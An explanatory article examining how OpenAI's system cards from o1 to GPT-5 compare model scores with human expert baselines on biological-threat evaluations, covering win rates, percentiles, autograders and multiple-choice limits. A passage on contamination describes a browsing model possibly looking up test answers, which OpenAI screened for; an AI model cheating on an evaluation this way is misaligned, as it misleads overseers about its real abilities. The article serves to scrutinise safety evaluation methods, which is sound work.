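# Expert comparison benchmarks in OpenAI's system cards from o1 to GPT-5

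## The system cards, the risk levels and what an expert baseline is

OpenAI publishes a system card with a new AI model to report how it tested the model for safety and what risks it found. In part of each card from o1 to GPT-5, OpenAI assesses whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would mean trying to make one, so the company instead asks the model questions about planning, laboratory technique and failed experiments. For several of these tests, it also reports the scores of human specialists, most of them biologists with doctorates, beside the model's.

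The first card in the series, the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) of 12 September 2024, covers o1-preview and o1-mini, models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The card for the finished o1 (OpenAI, 2024), dated 5 December 2024, has the same title, so only the date and model names distinguish the two. OpenAI published a card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, on 31 January 2025. The *Deep Research System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) of 25 February covers a product that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. The card for GPT-4.5 followed two days later. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) of 16 April covers two reasoning models that can browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) of 17 July covers a system that operates a browser and a terminal for its user. The last card in the series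 is the *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) of 7 August.

### Medium and High

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for rating dangerous capabilities and tying safeguards to the rating. Its first version, a beta from December 2023, applied to every card up to GPT-4.5. It covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), persuasion, and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model Low, Medium, High or Critical on each, once without its safety measures and once with them. Under the framework's rule, as restated in the o1 card, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safety measures was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

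In biology, the Medium and High levels differ in whom a model can help. A model meets the Medium level if it can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. It meets the High level if it can meaningfully help novices create such a threat, according to the deep research card. OpenAI rated o1-preview, o1 and deep research Medium.

OpenAI gave its reason for dividing the levels this way in its summary for o1. Experts already have most of what they need, so a model that helps them adds only a limited risk, though OpenAI thought the capability might be an early sign of what was coming. People without training lack much more, and OpenAI judged that o1 could not make up the difference, because creating a biological threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the model could not replace. A model that did make up the difference would let more people cause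 such harm.

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and the o3 and o4-mini card was the first under Version 2. The card listed three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had dropped persuasion and removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the name of the biological category. In the biological assessment, it repeated the sentence about helping experts with operational planning but removed the clause that had tied it to a Medium rating. It assessed only whether the models reached High, and concluded that they did not. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must produce a Safeguards Report and show that the protections around the model are sufficient.

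The definition of High also changed, but later than the framework did. The April card still referred to novices creating known biological threats. By July OpenAI was defining High as the ability to "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and it used the same definition for GPT-5. The newer definition is about the harm caused and is no longer limited to known agents. OpenAI treated both ChatGPT agent and GPT-5's reasoning model as High as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that either met the definition.

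Neither version of High includes a test score. Under the first framework, OpenAI used what it called indicators to map results on particular tests to possible risk levels. When a result reached or came near an indicator's threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group looked at the data more closely and then settled the level. If a novice lacks only an expert's knowledge to become a biological threat, a model that answers as well as an expert might supply it, and an expert's score marks roughly where that risk begins. For one test in the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explicitly named a high expert score as its "indicative threshold" for models.

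The High risk level describes novice uplift, which is how much more a non-expert can do with a model than with other resources such as the internet. An expert baseline is a much cheaper substitute for measuring that uplift, but it leaves a gap in the reasoning because no novice takes part in the test.

### Expert baselines and how to summarise them

An expert baseline is the score that human experts obtained on the same test as the model. Experts' scores differ, and OpenAI has used several methods to reduce them to a single number. The median expert baseline is the score that half of the experts exceed. The 80th percentile baseline is the score that only the top fifth exceed. The consensus baseline is the score of the experts' pooled answers, graded as a single submission.

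An invented example shows how much these baselines can differ. Suppose five specialists take a multiple-choice test of ten questions and score 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The median is 50%, because two people did better and two did worse. The 80th percentile is 60%, because only one of the five scored higher. The consensus score depends on how the five answered each question, so it can't be calculated from their totals. Suppose three of them chose the correct option on each of eight questions, only one did on the ninth while the other four chose the same wrong option, and nobody did on the tenth. If the group's answer is the option with the most votes, the group scores 80%, which is higher than any member's score.

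A model that scored 55% on this test would be ahead of the median specialist, but behind the 80th percentile and 25 points behind the consensus. A reader who saw only the comparison with the median would get a better impression of the model than one who saw only the comparison with the consensus.

Consensus also has the least settled definition of the three. If the group in the example earned credit whenever at least one member was right, the same answers would give it a score of 90%. OpenAI reported consensus figures in the cards from o1 to GPT-5 without stating which rule it had applied. In the September 2024 card, OpenAI also used the word in a different sense, labelling some charts "Consensus@32" to mean that the model answers each question 32 times and its most common answer counts.

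The expert baseline OpenAI reports varies by card as well as by test. On the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI compared o1 with the median and the consensus. Four months later, it compared o3 with the 80th percentile and the consensus on what it described as the same test. For virology questions, OpenAI at first used an average of human scores, then a median in the GPT-5 card.

### Models with and without refusals

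OpenAI often tests a different version of a model from the one it releases. It trains its released models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a question about pathogens scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. OpenAI therefore also tests internal versions to measure capability. In the first cards it called these "pre-mitigation" models, and explained that their final stage of training was different and left out the launched product's additional safety training. The "post-mitigation" model is the launched version or one close to it. From the o3 card onward, the usual term for the internal versions is "helpful-only", which OpenAI defined as a model trained to respond to prompts "even if they are unsafe". Pre-mitigation and helpful-only models serve the same purpose, though OpenAI did not say that it trained them in the same way.

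Versions also differ in web access. A model that can browse may find a test's answers online and score well without solving the problems, which is known as contamination. OpenAI discussed this at length in the deep research card, because deep research was built to search. Excluding the test from the training data is not enough, since the model can still look up any answers on the public internet. OpenAI responded by blocking websites that hold answers, screening the model's search records for cheating, and writing new tests that it kept unpublished. Browsing can also raise a score legitimately, when the model finds useful background but still has to work out the answer.

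Even with refusals removed, OpenAI described its results as a lower bound. Better prompting, further training or more time might draw out abilities that its testers missed.

### The tests

Questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting recur. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people seldom write down and learn by doing the work or from those who do it. In a troubleshooting question, the respondent reads about a failed experiment and has to say what went wrong or how to fix it. The experiment usually follows a protocol, a written laboratory procedure.

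The tests differ in how they are marked. Multiple-choice answers need only an answer key, while longer written answers need a judge. For the long-form questions on biological threats, OpenAI used an autograder, a language model that marks each answer against a rubric. The model was a version of o1-preview without refusals, and OpenAI checked its marks against a biosecurity expert's. In the expert comparisons, human judges read a model's answer and an expert's answer to the same question and chose the better one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which they preferred the model's answer, so 50% means parity.

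Three outside organisations supplied much of the material. Gryphon Scientific is a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, SecureBio is a biosecurity research group, and FutureHouse is a research laboratory that applies AI to biology. The table leaves out two of the eight cards, those for o3-mini and GPT-4.5.

| Test | Format | Questions | Maker | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
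| Long-form biorisk questions | Long written answers, autograder | Not given | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | All six |
| Expert comparisons | Judges choose between model's and expert's long answers | Not given | OpenAI, using long-form biorisk questions | o1-preview, o1 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple choice | Not given | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | All six |
| Tacit knowledge brainstorm | Open-ended | 50 | OpenAI, from the experience of scientists whom Gryphon Scientific found | o1 |
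| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 108 | FutureHouse | o1-preview |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Short written answers | 108 | OpenAI, adapted from FutureHouse | o1, deep research, o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 |
| BioLP-Bench | Short written answers | 800, from 11 protocols | Published benchmark | o1, deep research |
| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | Multiple choice; one correct option at first, several in the GPT-5 card | 350 | SecureBio; the GPT-5 card adds the Center for AI Safety | o1, deep research, o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 |
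| WMDP Biology | Multiple choice | Not given | Published benchmark | Deep research |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short written answers | 156 (52 protocols, three each) | OpenAI with PhD scientists | GPT-5 |
| SecureBio's outside assessment | Question sets, computer tasks and free probing | Varies | SecureBio | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 |

In a few other exercises, the experts worked with the model or judged it but did not take a test of their own. For example, six biologists had a week with o1 while they answered long-form questions, and seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with ChatGPT agent and then rated it. These exercises produced opinions and ratings, so they have no baseline in the sense used here.

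### Web pages and original documents

OpenAI keeps some of the cards as web pages and edits them. The GPT-5 page still says "Published August 7, 2025", but OpenAI added a section to it on 24 April 2026. The new section covers monitoring of the model's reasoning and does not change the biology tests. Because it is in the middle of the document, section numbers cited in 2025 may now point to the wrong place. For o3 and o4-mini, the date to cite is the one on the PDF, 16 April 2025, whatever date the web page shows.

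In the o3 and GPT-5 cards, OpenAI noted that its scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The virology test itself also changed. SecureBio made the questions harder by allowing several correct options, and OpenAI used the new version in the GPT-5 card under the old title, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

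## Biothreat planning questions: model answers judged against expert answers

The long-form biorisk questions ask how someone would plan and create a biological threat. OpenAI designed them with Gryphon Scientific and divides them into five stages: Ideation, Acquisition, Magnification, Formulation and Release. It calls the last four the stages of "physical success". Each question has a detailed rubric. OpenAI keeps the full set private to avoid spreading dangerous information.

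The expert comparisons and the autograder scoring used the same questions. The expert answers came from an earlier experiment, which followed an even earlier one.

### The GPT-4 and GPT-4o studies

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which OpenAI published on 31 January 2024, describes the first experiment. It tested whether GPT-4 helped people find information about biological threats that they would not have found with the internet alone. The participants were fifty biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and gave the other half GPT-4 as well. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the halves that was larger than chance would produce could be attributed to GPT-4.

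Gryphon's specialists wrote five tasks, one for each stage. They based each task on a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a single plan. A virologist marked the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which participants had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the marks, and an autograder checked them again. Participants who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy credit for the more advanced steps that followed.

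Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points among experts and 0.25 points among students, compared with participants who did not have it. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though the company noted that a single uncorrected test of total accuracy would have been significant. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even that conclusion might overstate the results. The study had about 25 people in each of its four groups, so it could detect only very large effects and could not rule out a moderate one.

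Access to GPT-4 also raised the marks for completeness, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though again not significantly. OpenAI was unsure whether participants with GPT-4 knew more or had just written more, because language models write at length, while people searching the internet do not always write down every detail they recognise as relevant. The same doubt applies to any comparison between a model's written answer and a person's.

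OpenAI described the second experiment much more briefly, in one paragraph of the *GPT-4o System Card*. OpenAI again recruited experts and novices, and randomly assigned them to answer with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o trained to answer dangerous questions directly. Gryphon again helped design the questions and rubrics, and the tasks covered the same five stages. OpenAI did not give the number of participants, define an expert or a novice, or explain whether the people with a model could also use the internet. It showed the pass rates in a chart but did not discuss them in the text. The web version of the card has the same paragraph and adds none of these details.

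OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats, concluding that it did not advance biological threat creation enough for a Medium rating. In a post about the system card, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman said he thought the chart plainly showed that GPT-4o improved people's performance, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. He was also puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts. If he read the chart correctly, the questions may depend less on training in biology than on the ability to search and write up the results, which would make an expert's answer a weaker standard than the word "expert" implies.

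### How the paired comparison worked

The expert answers in the later comparison came from experts in the GPT-4o study who had access only to the internet. OpenAI took their three highest-scoring responses, presumably the top three for each question, and picked one at random whenever it needed an expert answer. It then adjusted the formatting to limit differences in style between that answer and the model's.

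Biologists with doctorates compared the two answers to each question on three criteria: accuracy, "understanding" (which answer was easier to understand) and "ease of execution" (which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory). These evaluators wrote no answers for the comparison. A separate group of experts had written the human answers for the GPT-4o study.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 first reported the exercise, with 44 evaluators and 5,575 comparisons. The December card lists 46 evaluators and "thousands" of comparisons. The win rates below are for model versions without refusals. Those for o1 come from the December card, and the rest come from the September card.

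| Model | Accuracy | Understanding | Ease of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5% | 61.2% | 54.1% |
| o1-mini | 67.4% | 50.6% | 79.6% |
| o1-preview | 72.4% | 69.5% | 74.3% |
| o1 | 75% | 69% | 80% |

Evaluators preferred o1's answer to the expert's in three out of four comparisons on accuracy, and slightly more often on ease of execution. GPT-4o was about even with the experts on both and somewhat ahead on understanding. OpenAI described GPT-4o as "competitive" with the experts on all three. OpenAI wrote on the card's web page that it had run these tests on a near-final version of o1, and that later changes had improved how well the model followed instructions and formats.

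### What a 75% win rate means

OpenAI compared the models' answers with the experts' best ones. If the internet-only group in the GPT-4o study had 25 experts, as in the GPT-4 study, the top three responses would be the best 12%. A model that wins half its comparisons against those answers would probably win more than half against the typical expert's, so o1's result is more impressive than the phrase "expert baseline" implies. GPT-4o roughly matched those answers, but OpenAI had rated it Low in biology, whereas OpenAI went on to rate o1 Medium. A model could therefore match the best expert answers in this exercise and still get OpenAI's lowest rating.

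However, the best answers in a group are not necessarily good. In the GPT-4 study, very few participants scored 9 or 10 for accuracy on any stage except Ideation, and OpenAI held that in principle only a 10 meant someone could carry out the step successfully. Participants spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each task, in supervised sessions of up to five hours. OpenAI did not give the time limits for the GPT-4o study, but if they were similar, o1's answers were compared with what a good biologist could write in half an hour, and a biologist who worked on the same problem for several weeks might do much better.

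A win rate also measures preference, and people can prefer an answer that is wrong. If both answers leave out the same essential step, one of them still wins. The rubric in the GPT-4 study reduced this problem because answers earned no credit for anything after a missing step. OpenAI did not report giving its evaluators a rubric, so they may have judged accuracy by their own knowledge and by how convincing the answer was. Consistent formatting still leaves differences in length and detail, which probably favour the model for the reason OpenAI had given in January. The company did not say whether evaluators knew which answer was the model's, although it had said that the markers in the GPT-4 study did not know who had used a model.

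Ease of execution is the hardest of the three measures to interpret, because nobody carried out the procedures. o1-mini scored higher than o1-preview on it (79.6% to 74.3%), although it scored lower on accuracy and much lower on understanding. The smaller model may have proposed simpler procedures, or its procedures may have looked easier because they left out the difficult parts, which a reader might not notice.

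The win rates are less precise than they would be if all 5,575 comparisons were independent, like coin tosses. OpenAI tested five model versions in September, so an even split would have given each about 1,115 comparisons. With that many independent comparisons, a win rate of 72% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. But the 44 evaluators made about 127 comparisons each, and an evaluator who preferred detailed answers would have favored them every time. The expert answers were also reused. If there were five questions, as in the GPT-4 study, all the comparisons would have used only fifteen expert answers.

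Statisticians allow for this repetition by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Here *m* is the number of observations that share a source, such as the same expert answer, and *ρ* measures how alike those observations are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With fifteen answers, each would appear in about 74 of a model's 1,115 comparisons. If *ρ* is 0.1, a fairly weak resemblance, the divisor is about 8.3, and the 1,115 comparisons are equivalent to about 134 independent ones. The margin of error grows to between 7 and 8 points. The number of questions and the value of *ρ* are assumptions, and this calculation leaves out the evaluators' habits, which would widen the margin further.

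On these assumptions, o1-preview and o1 are still clearly ahead of the expert answers on accuracy, since both are more than 20 points above parity. The gap of less than three points between them is too small to interpret, and OpenAI described the two models as performing similarly. More comparisons by the same evaluators would not help much. A firmer result would need more questions, more expert answers and probably more evaluators.

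OpenAI published no overall win rates for the versions with safety training, because they consistently refused to answer at certain stages. This was reasonable, since an average would have mixed the quality of their answers with how often they refused, but it left a large part of the comparisons out of the published rates. Two of the five versions in September had safety training, as did three of the seven in December. OpenAI did not name the stages at which these versions refused, or publish their win rates for the stages at which they answered.

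OpenAI repeated the exercise in its *o3-mini System Card* of January 2025, adding two versions of o3-mini and again reporting 46 evaluators. The version without refusals did better than o1 and the expert answers on all three measures.

### Experts who used the models

The paired comparison measures a model's answers against a person's, but not how well a person answers when using the model. To test this, OpenAI asked the six biologists who had a week with o1 to answer the long-form questions while talking to it. In its list of tests, OpenAI described the purpose as comparing how well experts do "with model assistance vs. without".

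The published results do not answer that question, because OpenAI reported no scores for the experts' answers and described no control group working on the same questions without o1. Instead, it surveyed the six biologists afterwards. All six found o1 significantly useful beyond what the internet offered and said it sped up their searches. Two said it helped significantly by providing information they would not have found online. The biologists also noticed that it sometimes invented details or got them wrong.

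These opinions are useful evidence of what the model was like to use. They are weaker evidence that it improved anyone's answers, because each biologist had to compare a week with o1 against an imagined week without it. People can misjudge even whether a tool saved them time. In the GPT-4 study, which did have a control group, OpenAI found no evidence that access to the model made participants faster. o1 is a stronger model, and its users had a week rather than five hours, so they may have saved time, but the study can't confirm this without a control group.

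The small numbers also make comparisons between models unreliable. OpenAI had run the same exercise with o1-preview, also with six biologists, and again all six reported faster searches and two found information they would otherwise have missed. Of the seven biologists who used o3-mini, four said it sped up their searches and provided information they would not have found online, and one described it mainly as a "starting point" for research. Taken literally, these results would suggest that o3-mini was less useful for searching than o1, although o3-mini's answers had done better in the paired comparison. With six or seven people in each exercise, the difference could easily come from who took part or how they phrased their replies.

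OpenAI moved away from the design best suited to measuring uplift. In its studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it randomly assigned people to different kinds of help and scored what they wrote. With the o1 models, it stopped reporting results for a group working without the model, just as it judged that its models could help experts plan biothreats.

### The autograder and the 20% mark

By the deep research card of February 2025, OpenAI had dropped both the paired comparison and the expert exercise without explaining why. It kept the long-form questions but reported only the models' rubric scores, which the earlier cards had also included.

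OpenAI checked its o1-preview autograder's marks with a biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubrics and the autograder in response to the expert's comments. It did not report how often the expert and the autograder agreed. The autograder did the marking itself, whereas in the GPT-4 study a language model only checked marks that two people had already settled. An autograder can mark many more answers than a person, and for the first card OpenAI averaged each result over 200 trials. An autograder also applies the same rubric to every model, which the paired comparison did not do.

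Using o1-preview as the autograder is risky because it marked its own answers in the September card and those of more capable successors in later cards. A detailed rubric reduces the risk, since the autograder mostly has to check whether particular points are present. The rubric helps less when an answer includes the right points but also a serious mistake that o1-preview would miss. Without an agreement rate, outsiders cannot tell how often this happened.

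At first OpenAI described the rubric scores in general terms. o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 did well on the four physical stages, often much better than GPT-4o, and poorly on Ideation. In the text of the o3-mini card, OpenAI gave a figure, reporting that on each physical stage the version without refusals either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or passed more than 20% of the time. For deep research, OpenAI dropped the comparison with GPT-4o and reported that the version without refusals or web access scored above 20% at every stage, including Ideation. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports the same for the helpful-only versions of both models. The exact rates are in charts.

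None of these three cards explains why 20% matters. The wording in the o3-mini card, with its two alternative conditions, resembles a rule set in advance, and 20% may have been one of the indicators that prompted OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to look more closely, but OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI also gave no expert score alongside the 20% mark, so readers cannot tell whether a model that scores 25% on these rubrics is above an expert score of, say, 15% or far below one of 90%.

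OpenAI had been more open about an earlier threshold. In the GPT-4 study, it treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a level for increased concern, reasoning that scores close to 10 also deserved attention. It reported how the results changed at other cut-offs and warned that turning such scores into a risk threshold was difficult and needed more research.

There is an argument for a low mark such as 20%. If each attempt at a question has a one in five chance of passing, independently of the others, someone who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one passing answer (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), and someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance. A modest pass rate could therefore be worrying if the person asking can recognise the good answer among the bad ones. An expert often could, but a novice might well not. The argument also fails if the model always passes the same fifth of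 the questions and always fails the rest, since asking again would gain nothing. OpenAI's mark does not distinguish between these cases.

From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI also described the test as reaching saturation, the point at which models score too well for it to separate stronger ones from weaker ones. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI said the helpful-only models seemed able to bring together information related to biological risk across all five stages. The launch versions of both models refused every question on operational planning. The launched deep research model had likewise refused every question at the four physical stages, scoring 0%.

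Scoring above 20% is not enough to show saturation, since a model at 25% still fails most of the time. Human scores would have made the claim easier to judge, and OpenAI already had pass rates for experts and novices from the GPT-4o study. It also reused that study's expert answers in the paired comparison, so it could have run the autograder on them and printed the results beside the models' scores. The cards for o3-mini, deep research, and o3 and o4-mini do not report such results, so the planning questions no longer had an expert baseline just as OpenAI began to warn that its models were close to helping novices.

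## Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice scores against expert percentiles

OpenAI used its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting from o1-preview to GPT-5. From the finished o1 onwards, it reported expert scores beside the models', and it kept doing so after the planning questions no longer had an expert baseline. In its list of tests for o1, OpenAI described the multiple-choice test's purpose as finding out whether models can "answer as well as experts" on difficult questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

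### The two types of question

OpenAI made the questions with Gryphon Scientific. They cover the same five stages as the planning questions and focus on the points where a lack of tacit knowledge would hinder someone. OpenAI has not published the questions, and its cards do not give the number of questions or of options for each.

OpenAI defined the two types of question by who could answer them. A tacit knowledge question is meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, because finding the answer requires tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers or knowing people who do the work. A troubleshooting question is meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience, because only people who have tried the protocol know the answer. In baking, a tacit knowledge question might ask which flour a bakery uses for a loaf when its published recipe names a different one. A troubleshooting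 question might ask why the loaf comes out dense even when the baker follows the recipe.

### Scores from o1-preview to GPT-5

OpenAI put most of the model scores in charts, and the September 2024 chart is labelled with its values. The text gives exact figures only for deep research. For o1, o3, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it states only whether the models were above or below the expert scores.

| Card | Model scores | Expert scores | OpenAI's description |
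|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | GPT-4o 66.7%; o1-mini 70.0% without safety training, 66.7% with it; o1-preview 69.1% and 66.7% | None | o1-preview without safety training and o1-mini "non-trivially" ahead of GPT-4o |
| o1, December 2024 | No figures in text | Median 57%, consensus 80% | All models above the median, none above the consensus |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 68% without browsing, 72% with it | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Most models above 63%, none above 80% |
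| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | No figures in text | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | All plotted models except o3-mini above 63%, none above 80% |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No figures in text | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | All models above 63%, none above 80% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | No figures in text | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | o3 still the best; all models above 63%, none above 80% |

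"Non-trivially" was generous for the September results. Without safety training, o1-preview led GPT-4o by 2.4 points and o1-mini by 3.3. With safety training, both tied with GPT-4o. OpenAI had said that "o1-preview" and "o1-mini" meant the versions with safety training unless it noted otherwise, and on that reading o1-mini had no lead.

GPT-4o's score matters more than the small gaps above it. At 66.7%, it exceeded both the median expert score that OpenAI reported in December and the 80th percentile score that OpenAI used later. As in the paired comparison, GPT-4o had a Low rating despite a strong result against experts.

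A difference in method weakens this comparison, because the September figures score the model's most common answer in 32 attempts, while an expert presumably answers each question once. A model that picks the correct option 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time would fail most single attempts, but its most common answer would usually be correct. GPT-4o's score from single attempts may therefore have been lower than 66.7%.

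OpenAI reported scores of 68% and 72% for deep research. The higher score must be the one with browsing, because OpenAI also reported a 4% gain from browsing, although its wording, "(with and without browsing)", implies the opposite order. The 72% score was nine points above the 80th percentile expert and eight below the consensus.

After that, OpenAI's descriptions hardly changed. Nearly every model it tested scored between 63% and 80%, a range wide enough to be consistent with a lot of progress or none. The most informative new statement came in August 2025, when OpenAI wrote that o3 was "still the highest performing model" on the test. OpenAI had also run its biological tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that gives GPT-5 extra computation in parallel, and apparently this did not beat o3 either. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High, but not o3, even though neither model beat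 o3 on this test, so a higher score on it cannot have been the reason for the different treatment.

OpenAI's results are only a lower bound on the models' abilities, so the finding that no model passed 80% is also weaker evidence than the finding that most passed 63%. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had failed to draw out what o1 could do. He found o1's scores on a large portion of the preparedness tests so unreasonably low that he would not take the tests seriously as assessments. He also argued that the data did not describe the model OpenAI had released. If he was right, o1's position below the consensus in December is weak evidence of its limits.

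### Guessing and elimination

Multiple-choice scores include some lucky guesses. Suppose each question has *k* options, and a test-taker knows a fraction *g* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. The expected score is *s* = *g* + (1 − *g*)/*k*, so *g* = (*ks* − 1)/(*k* − 1). If the Gryphon questions have four options each, the median expert's 57% corresponds to knowing 43% of the answers, the 80th percentile score of 63% to knowing 51%, and deep research's 72% to knowing 63%. The correction lowers every figure but leaves the order the same, so blind guessing does not explain why the models beat most experts.

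Elimination is harder to correct for. Someone who knew none of the answers in advance, but could rule out every wrong option on a third of the questions and all but one on the rest, would score 67% on average. GPT-4o scored about the same in September, though there is no evidence that it reached its score this way.

Experts can eliminate options too, so elimination distorts the comparison only if models are better at it. They might be, because a question writer may make the correct option longer or more carefully qualified than the others, and a model trained on huge amounts of text could detect such patterns more reliably than a biologist who is thinking about the laboratory. If a model scored well above chance when shown the options without the question, the wording would be revealing some of the answers. OpenAI did not report such a test.

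OpenAI's results on another test suggest that question format can greatly affect scores. The final version of o1-preview scored 81% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's test of protocol troubleshooting. When OpenAI adapted the same questions to require short written answers, which it called "harder and more realistic", o1-preview scored below the median expert's 42%, a fall of at least 39 points. Some of the fall may come from differences in scoring, since the 81% was based on the most common answer in 32 attempts, and a written answer can be partly right and still fail. But if o1-preview could diagnose most of these faults without seeing the options, its score should not have fallen so far.

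Scores on the Gryphon questions may not drop in the same way, and OpenAI did not report a version with written answers. It also gave no expert score for the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, so it is unclear how much a human specialist's score would drop with written answers. If experts' scores dropped as much as the models' did, the ranking would stay the same.

### Whether written options can test unwritten knowledge

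Tacit knowledge includes facts that people could easily state if asked but that nobody has written down, such as which flour the bakery really uses. It also includes physical skill and trained perception, such as knowing by touch when dough is ready to bake. A multiple-choice question can test the unwritten facts, because once a specialist has written the answer as an option, a reader can judge it like any other statement. But no written question, in any format, can test whether someone can judge dough by touch.

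OpenAI's conclusion about o1 fits this narrower reading, since it evidently did not take a high test score as proof of hands-on laboratory skills. All the models beat the median expert on a test that included questions for people with hands-on experience, but OpenAI still judged that they could not replace those skills.

Even when people can put knowledge into words, choosing the correct answer on a test is easier than applying that knowledge. In a laboratory, someone has to notice that an experiment has gone wrong and work out which details matter. The test removes this work because a specialist has already described the problem and included the correct explanation among the options. A novice who asks a model for help might leave out the one detail that explains the failure, and the model might then give a sensible but wrong answer.

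The median expert's score of 57% also suggests that the questions are less obscure than OpenAI intended. If only people who had tried a protocol knew the answer, everyone else would have to guess, and with four options would be right about 25% of the time. One biologist is unlikely to have tried protocols from all five stages and also to know the right people in every field. Experts must have worked out many of the answers from general training or by elimination, and a model could do the same.

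However, the same 57% is evidence that the test isn't easy. Half of the experts got at least about two-fifths of the questions wrong, so neither general training nor the wording of the options was enough for most of them to score high. A model that outscores them probably has some useful knowledge or reasoning ability, even if it isn't strictly tacit knowledge.

There are other reasons to use the test. OpenAI and Gryphon wrote the questions and never published them, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training or to find them online. Specialists chose the topics. Answers are marked against a key, which avoids the doubts about the o1-preview autograder used for the planning questions. OpenAI also described the set in the same words for almost a year, so it is a reasonable way to compare models if the scoring method stayed the same.

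### Gains from browsing

Browsing raised deep research's score by 4 points, and OpenAI reported a 7-point gain for the launch candidate of o3. A web search should not help this much if the answers really required a conversation with a paper's author. OpenAI found no gain for o4-mini, the smaller model in the same card as o3. For ChatGPT agent, it mentioned "some uplift from browsing" without giving a figure.

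Since the answer key was not online, the models probably found background information that let them work out an answer or reject a wrong option. A thesis or an old methods section might contain a detail that the question writer believed had never been published. This could matter for the risk, because a model that finds such a detail and recognises its importance could help a novice who might do neither. But a question that a model answers this way measures research skill more than tacit knowledge.

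The gains are small enough that chance could account for some of them. On a test of 100 questions, four points would be four questions. OpenAI calculated its confidence intervals by resampling a model's repeated attempts at the same questions, which it treated as fixed by default. It warned that this method can understate the uncertainty when a set is very small. The intervals do not include how much a score would change if Gryphon had written a different set of equally difficult questions, and readers cannot estimate this because OpenAI did not give the size of the set.

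o4-mini's result is consistent with chance, but it could also mean that a smaller model makes poorer use of what it finds. OpenAI did not say which questions browsing helped with. A breakdown by type would have been useful, because a gain on the questions about unpublished facts would suggest that those facts were online after all.

### Expert-level questions without expert scores

OpenAI tested o1 on two other sets that it described as requiring specialist knowledge, but it gave no expert score for either. One was "Radiological and Nuclear Expert Knowledge", which has 87 multiple-choice questions. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and a security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions, which require tacit knowledge, connections between fields and additional calculations. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 70% and that deep research later scored 74% with browsing.

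Here "expert" describes how difficult the questions are meant to be, and the cards don't report how actual experts score on them. A nuclear specialist might score 50% or 95%, and o1's 70% would mean something different in each case. The gap between the two models is also only three or four questions. If the 87 questions were a random sample from a much larger pool, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way.

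Besides considering this score, OpenAI had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics hold 42 conversations with a version of o1 that did not refuse requests. After review, the specialists rated 32 of the conversations Low and 10 Medium. OpenAI rated the released o1 Low for radiological and nuclear weapons and Medium for biological and chemical ones. It acknowledged that using no classified information had limited what it could assess. In the deep research card, OpenAI added that fissile material and the equipment to process it are tightly controlled, expensive and difficult to conceal. Obstacles like these make a model's score on expert questions less alarming, so the same percentage can justify different ratings in different fields.

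The other set, which OpenAI called the tacit knowledge brainstorm, avoids some problems of multiple choice because the model had to propose its own answer. Each of its 50 questions came from a problem that a virologist or molecular biologist had solved during their career. OpenAI chose troubleshooting steps that were not widely known or available elsewhere.

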